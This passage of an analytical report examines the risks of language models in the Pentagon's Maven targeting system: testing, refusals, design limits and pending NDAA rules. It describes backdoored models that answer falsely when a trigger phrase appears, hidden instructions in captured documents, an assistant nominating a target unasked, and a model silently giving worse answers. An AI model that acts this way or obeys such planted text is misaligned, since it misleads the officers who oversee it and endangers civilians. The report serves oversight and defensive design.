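Khlaaf and colleagues argue that researchers have always been able to create hostile inputs that work across all existing general-purpose models, so an attacker could bypass any safeguards a military adds. Their evidence dates from 2024 and earlier. Developers have since trained models to resist hostile instructions, but a model that resists most of them can still fail against an enemy who keeps trying.

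An enemy can also tamper with a model before the armed forces receive it. Developers train general-purpose models on vast amounts of web text, and Khlaaf and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others on ways to guarantee that malicious examples enter datasets of this size. A poisoned model might work normally until its input contains a particular phrase, then give a false answer. The people who rate a model's answers during training could also damage it, deliberately or by accident.

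Trials without a failure offer little protection against either attack. The 3/n rule holds only if the test inputs resemble those the model will later receive, but an enemy can choose an input that no tester thought of. A model with a secret trigger phrase would almost certainly pass 3,000 ordinary trials.

Engineers usually guard against sabotage by tracing each part of a system to its source. In principle, the Pentagon could have traced the 150,000 hand-labelled images in Maven's first training sets, but it can't trace all the web pages and human ratings used to train a commercial language model. Khlaaf and colleagues see this as a reason to separate military models from commercial ones. They also quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

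Khlaaf and colleagues' other reason is that commercial models learn from personal data about civilians, and an adversary could use the same models to find and target people. The researchers therefore want policymakers to assess whether armed forces could build their own models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and better at protecting secrets.

But they also say that a military-only model would still be inaccurate, and that an adversary who could see its answers might still extract some of its training data. Such a model would not necessarily be narrow either, since Unit 8200 wanted its own Arabic model to be a chatbot. The main argument for purpose-built models is therefore security, and armed forces would still have to limit what each model does.

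### Refusals and replacement models

A language model can refuse a task, unlike an image classifier, which can only make errors such as missing a launcher. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether the ability to refuse makes a language model less safe.

If Anthropic is right that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a model that declines to pick targets by itself is working properly, even though the Pentagon treats refusals as a fault.

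If military models refuse as rarely as the public models did in the experiments, refusals are a poor safeguard. They would also seldom disrupt an operation, although real requests could trigger more refusals than fictional ones.

One advantage of a refusal over a bad answer is that the user notices it. If a model declines to summarize a report about a farmhouse, the analyst knows she still has to read the report. If it writes a fluent summary that leaves out the family inside, she may never find out about them. A silent refusal, in which the model deliberately gives a worse answer without saying so, would be just as dangerous.

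An army that wants to add or remove refusals has to retrain the model or install another one. Either way, the parameters change, so the count of error-free trials restarts at zero. Error-free trials of the old version don't put an upper bound on the new version's error rate, though they may make testers more hopeful about it.

New models can also behave very differently. Drinkall concludes from the differences between the models in his games that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. By that reasoning, the Pentagon changed the risks when it replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, though nobody has published evidence of whether those risks rose or fell.

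Retesting the bridge function with a new model takes little work, because testers still have the 3,000 patrol reports and the right answers. A program can run the model on the reports and count the errors. For open-ended work, people usually have to judge the answers. At ten minutes each, 3,000 answers take 500 hours. A command with 200 different assistants would need 100,000 hours, or about 600 people working full time for a month.

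Hegseth's Pentagon strategy calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

Hegseth also ordered his department to eliminate "blockers" to, among other things, "test and evaluation and certification". The wording leaves unclear whether he saw testing itself as an obstacle or wanted to remove obstacles to testing. He set up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, use and "mission impact", but doesn't mention error rates.

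The 30-day target is reasonable in that a newer model may make fewer mistakes, and troops who wait a year for it have to work with the old model's faults. But a model that is better on average can still be worse at one important task, and a hurried test could easily miss this.

### Safer than what?

Defenders of MSS compare it with the slow and fragmented way staffs used to work. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief: "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action." He said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

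The old way had serious faults. CSIS reports that analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places, and that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. People can die when nobody watches footage that contains a warning, but no program's error rate includes those missed warnings.

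The strike on the school in Minab also supports Stanley's point, because separate systems kept an analyst's correction out of the main database.

Hegseth's written defense is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it). This is plausible when a drone is a minute away from a base, but much less convincing for a building that has been on a target list for months or years, because the staff has had plenty of time to check it. The strategy contains no estimate of either risk.

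A language model could make targeting safer even if it misses a larger share of errors than an officer does, because it can check more files. Suppose 1,000 target files contain 20 serious errors. If the staff has time to read only 300 files closely and catches 80 percent of the errors in them, it finds about five and leaves 15. A model that reads all 1,000 files and catches 60 percent of the errors would leave eight.

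But commanders might use the time saved to strike more targets. With 2,000 files and the same error rate, the model would miss 16, one more than the overloaded staff missed before. In this example, the model would make each strike safer but slightly increase the number of wrong strikes.

Most of the praise for MSS is also for the shared platform rather than the language model. Neither the Pentagon nor its critics have published a comparison of MSS with and without a language model, so the claim that adding one makes the whole system less safe remains unproven.

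The answer probably depends on the task. A model that summarizes cables nobody would otherwise have read is likely to help, even if it makes mistakes, as long as officers can open the originals. An agent that edits target records under time pressure is more likely to do harm, because its errors can spread before anyone notices them. DOT&E wants testers to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use software with a lot of AI. Those measurements would help show whether a model gives officers more time to check each target or just increases the number they have to check.

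## Ways to limit what the language model can do

An army can use a language model for reading and searching without giving it every power that an assistant in MSS can have. It can limit the model's output, tools and data, and set rules for the people who buy, test and use the model.

### One request in two designs

Suppose an analyst types, "List the launchers near this town." In an unrestricted design, the model can search any document, edit records and reply in free text. It takes "near" to mean within 10 kilometers, searches the past week's reports and writes:

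> Four launchers are near the town. The closest is at a warehouse 3 km to the north and appears ready to fire. I have nominated it as a target.

The answer does not show that two of the four are the same launcher under different report numbers, or that "ready to fire" comes from a captured document the enemy may have planted. The analyst also did not ask for a nomination.

In a restricted design, the model's only job is to turn her sentence into a search form:

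```
object:      missile launcher
center:      town selected on the map
radius:      10 km
last seen:   past 48 hours
```

She corrects the form if necessary and starts the search. An ordinary database query finds the records, and a calculator works out the distances. The results, which the model never receives, appear on the screen as a list of launchers, each linked to its source image or report.

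| What can go wrong | Unrestricted design | Restricted design |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstands "near" | The answer may hide the mistake | The form shows the radius before the search |
| The model invents a launcher | Possible | Impossible, because the list comes from the database |
| A captured document contains a hidden instruction | The model may follow it | The model doesn't read the document |
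| A record labels a school bus as a launcher | The bus appears in the answer | The bus appears in the list, with a link to its image |
| Only a free-text remark mentions a launcher | The model may find it | The search misses it |

The last row shows the main drawback. The restricted design does not let the model read free text, which is what language models are most useful for. It would have missed the analyst's remarks about the school in Minab, for example. A staff could add a second assistant to search such remarks and present the results as leads to check, but that assistant would again be vulnerable to hidden instructions.

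### The technical limits

The search form is an example of output in a fixed format. Software can enforce the format while the model writes by blocking any word fragment that would break it, so the model can't add a fifth line or invent a new type of object. A form with no "unclear" option forces the model to guess, but adding that option is easy. A wrong value that the format permits is harder to catch, as when a model translating spoken orders measures a distance from the wrong ship.

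Where officers need prose, developers can require a source for every statement. They number each passage the model receives, and a program rejects any sentence without a valid passage number. The program can't easily tell whether the passage supports the sentence, so somebody still has to check. At 30 seconds per statement, a summary with 12 statements would take six minutes to check, and 300 such summaries a day would take 30 hours. Passage numbers also don't reveal omissions. The first farmhouse summary, which left out the family, could have had a valid number after every sentence.

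Read-only access is probably the most dependable limit because it doesn't rely on the model's behavior. A model may fail to follow an instruction not to edit target records, but if its account has no write permission, the database will reject the edit. The account can also be denied permission to nominate targets or send orders to weapons. People would then have to enter nominations themselves, and at three minutes each, 500 a day would take 25 hours, or about three people working full time.

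David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. A read-only model clearly falls in the first group, but an analyst can still paste its output into a target file. The commander who approves the target may not know that a model wrote the text, unless the software labels it.

Separate calculators can handle distance and collateral damage, as well as fuel. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers everywhere, but at 35 degrees north a degree of longitude is about 91. If a model uses 111 for both, it will calculate that a launcher 0.1 degrees east of the town is 11.1 kilometers away instead of 9.1, and leave it off a list of launchers within 10 kilometers. A calculator gets this right every time. Collateral damage is harder to calculate because the estimate depends on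 who is in the building, and a calculator can't correct an outdated record of who is there.

An army can also replace the general-purpose model with smaller ones, each trained for a single task. A small model is cheaper to run and can do less if misused, but each one needs its own labeled training examples. Labeling 2,000 patrol reports at a minute each takes about 33 hours, which is reasonable for one function, but doing the same for 200 functions would take nearly 6,700 hours. Small models can also fail badly outside the conditions they were trained for. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, snowfall cut the share of tanks that MSS identified correctly to 30 percent.

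The last technical limit is to freeze a tested version of the model and repeat the tests after every change, including new instructions, tools or data sources, because any of these can alter the answers. The old version can stay in service during the tests, so the main drawback is delay, which conflicts with the Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days. Testers also need to repeat the tests regularly with recent cases, because the error rate can rise even when the software hasn't changed, for example if the enemy starts hiding launchers in delivery vans.

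### Testing guidance, legal review and contracts

The Pentagon's published guidance on testing AI already recognizes some of these problems, but it is only useful if someone has the time to follow it and the power to delay a release. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth's new board can also waive any requirement not set by law.

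Some requirements are law, such as Section 1533 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which gives a team drawn from several parts of the Pentagon the job of assessing AI models. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), predicts that the team's work will provide "essential institutional guardrails". ARI helped keep the section in the bill, so it has a reason to stress its importance.

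Legal review is an older safeguard. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States has not joined it, but Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review weapons. It is less clear whether a program that only summarizes reports or ranks targets counts as a means of warfare. If lawyers don't review such a program, they may never ask for its error rates.

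A review also needs updating when the model changes. In a commentary on targeting algorithms, Khachatryan cites a December 2024 United Nations General Assembly resolution affirming that the law of war applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. The resolution supports repeated reviews, although it doesn't bind governments as a treaty does.

Contracts can also set limits, as Anthropic tried to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons. The main objection is that an elected government, not a vendor, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. This objection is strong on matters of policy, such as how much surveillance of Americans to allow, but weaker on reliability, because the developer may know more than its customer about how the model fails. A crane manufacturer can state a maximum load without taking control of the construction work. But on a classified network, the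 developer has to trust officers to respect the limit.

Congress can answer the objection by setting the limits itself. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 has prohibitions on the same two subjects as Anthropic's exceptions, though the wording differs.

### The Senate's 2027 defense bill

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can change a directive without Congress, so the requirement would be harder to drop if it were law. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Hegseth's January strategy apparently dropped this requirement.

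The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026. Section 1647, its main AI provision, covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which Just Security explains as the ability to supervise or stop the system, ensure that its use is lawful and understand the circumstances in which it operates. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk levels, test them in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures. Operators would learn to question and override the software's output.

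The committee also wants to prohibit AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. Senator Elissa Slotkin's separate bill would let the defense secretary waive the autonomous weapons prohibition in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than trained people. The committee's version has no such waiver. The committee still urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association.

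The committee would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. A sworn declaration that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer made in June, in a lawsuit against xAI, shows why such records are needed. Just Security reports that, according to the declaration, a government version of Grok had contributed to work in MSS behind strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Grok's reported role is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's complaint that the department had depended on a single vendor. "Contributed" could mean anything from translating a report to ranking a target, and no one could tell which without detailed records.

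Other sections cover agents in general, including those unrelated to weapons. The committee's text, in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would have the Pentagon manage the testing, versions and updates of its agents and decide who may build or modify them. The Pentagon would also have to issue standards by December 2027 for what agents may do and which data they may access. These permissions are the closest the bill comes to the technical limits above. Section 1636 calls for a new definition of software vulnerability that covers hidden instructions and poisoned training data.

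### The House bill and software that only advises

The House bill is less strict about weapons but more explicit about advice. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon update its directive to cover AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The language tools in MSS fit that description well when officers use them for targeting. The new policy would have to address human responsibility, testing, training and the ability to trace decisions. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticizes the House draft for failing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons.

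| Provision | Main requirement | Does it reach software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Human responsibility, risk levels, tests, failure records | Yes, in targeting, though much of the wording suits weapons better |
| Senate, section 1653 | A clear human chain of command for the use of force | Only indirectly |
| Senate prohibitions | No AI nuclear launch decisions, certain surveillance or lethal force without human judgment | Mostly no, though the surveillance ban might |
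| Senate, sections 1641 and 1642 | Testing, version control and permissions for agents | Yes, if the software is an agent |
| House, section 1502 | Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Yes |
| House, section 1524 | A wider policy on weapons and decision support | Yes, explicitly |

The administration opposes section 1524. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) calls the section's language imprecise and argues that the degree of "human involvement" is hard to define and measure. It objects to the metrics and constraints for decision-support software on similar grounds, and warns that the section would slow the fielding of tools that save American lives.

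To help judge whether people review the model's recommendations carefully, the Pentagon could record how long a commander has a file open, how many sources the staff check and how often people reject a recommendation. But an officer can leave a file open without reading it, and a high rejection rate may mean bad software rather than careful review. Officials could use these numbers to identify careless reviews, such as 50 approvals in ten minutes, but not to prove that a review was careful.

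Neither bill deals with the pace of a campaign. Just Security points out that the proposals don't settle how much time and information a person needs to review hundreds of recommendations. They also barely cover the work before the final decision, such as nominating targets and studying people's daily movements, where a language model is most likely to be used. ARI published a letter asking Congress to require that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". To enforce that, a law or regulation would probably have to limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour, which commanders would resist.

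Outside groups have pressed Congress to keep the AI provisions. In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to include strong safeguards in the final act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, the day after the administration published its objections. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July. In mid-November the Senate still had not taken up its bill, and staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were pushing to add chip export limits to the final bill.

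If Congress doesn't enact a compromise before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they would lead the work on a new version. Senator Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill that section 1647 is largely based on.
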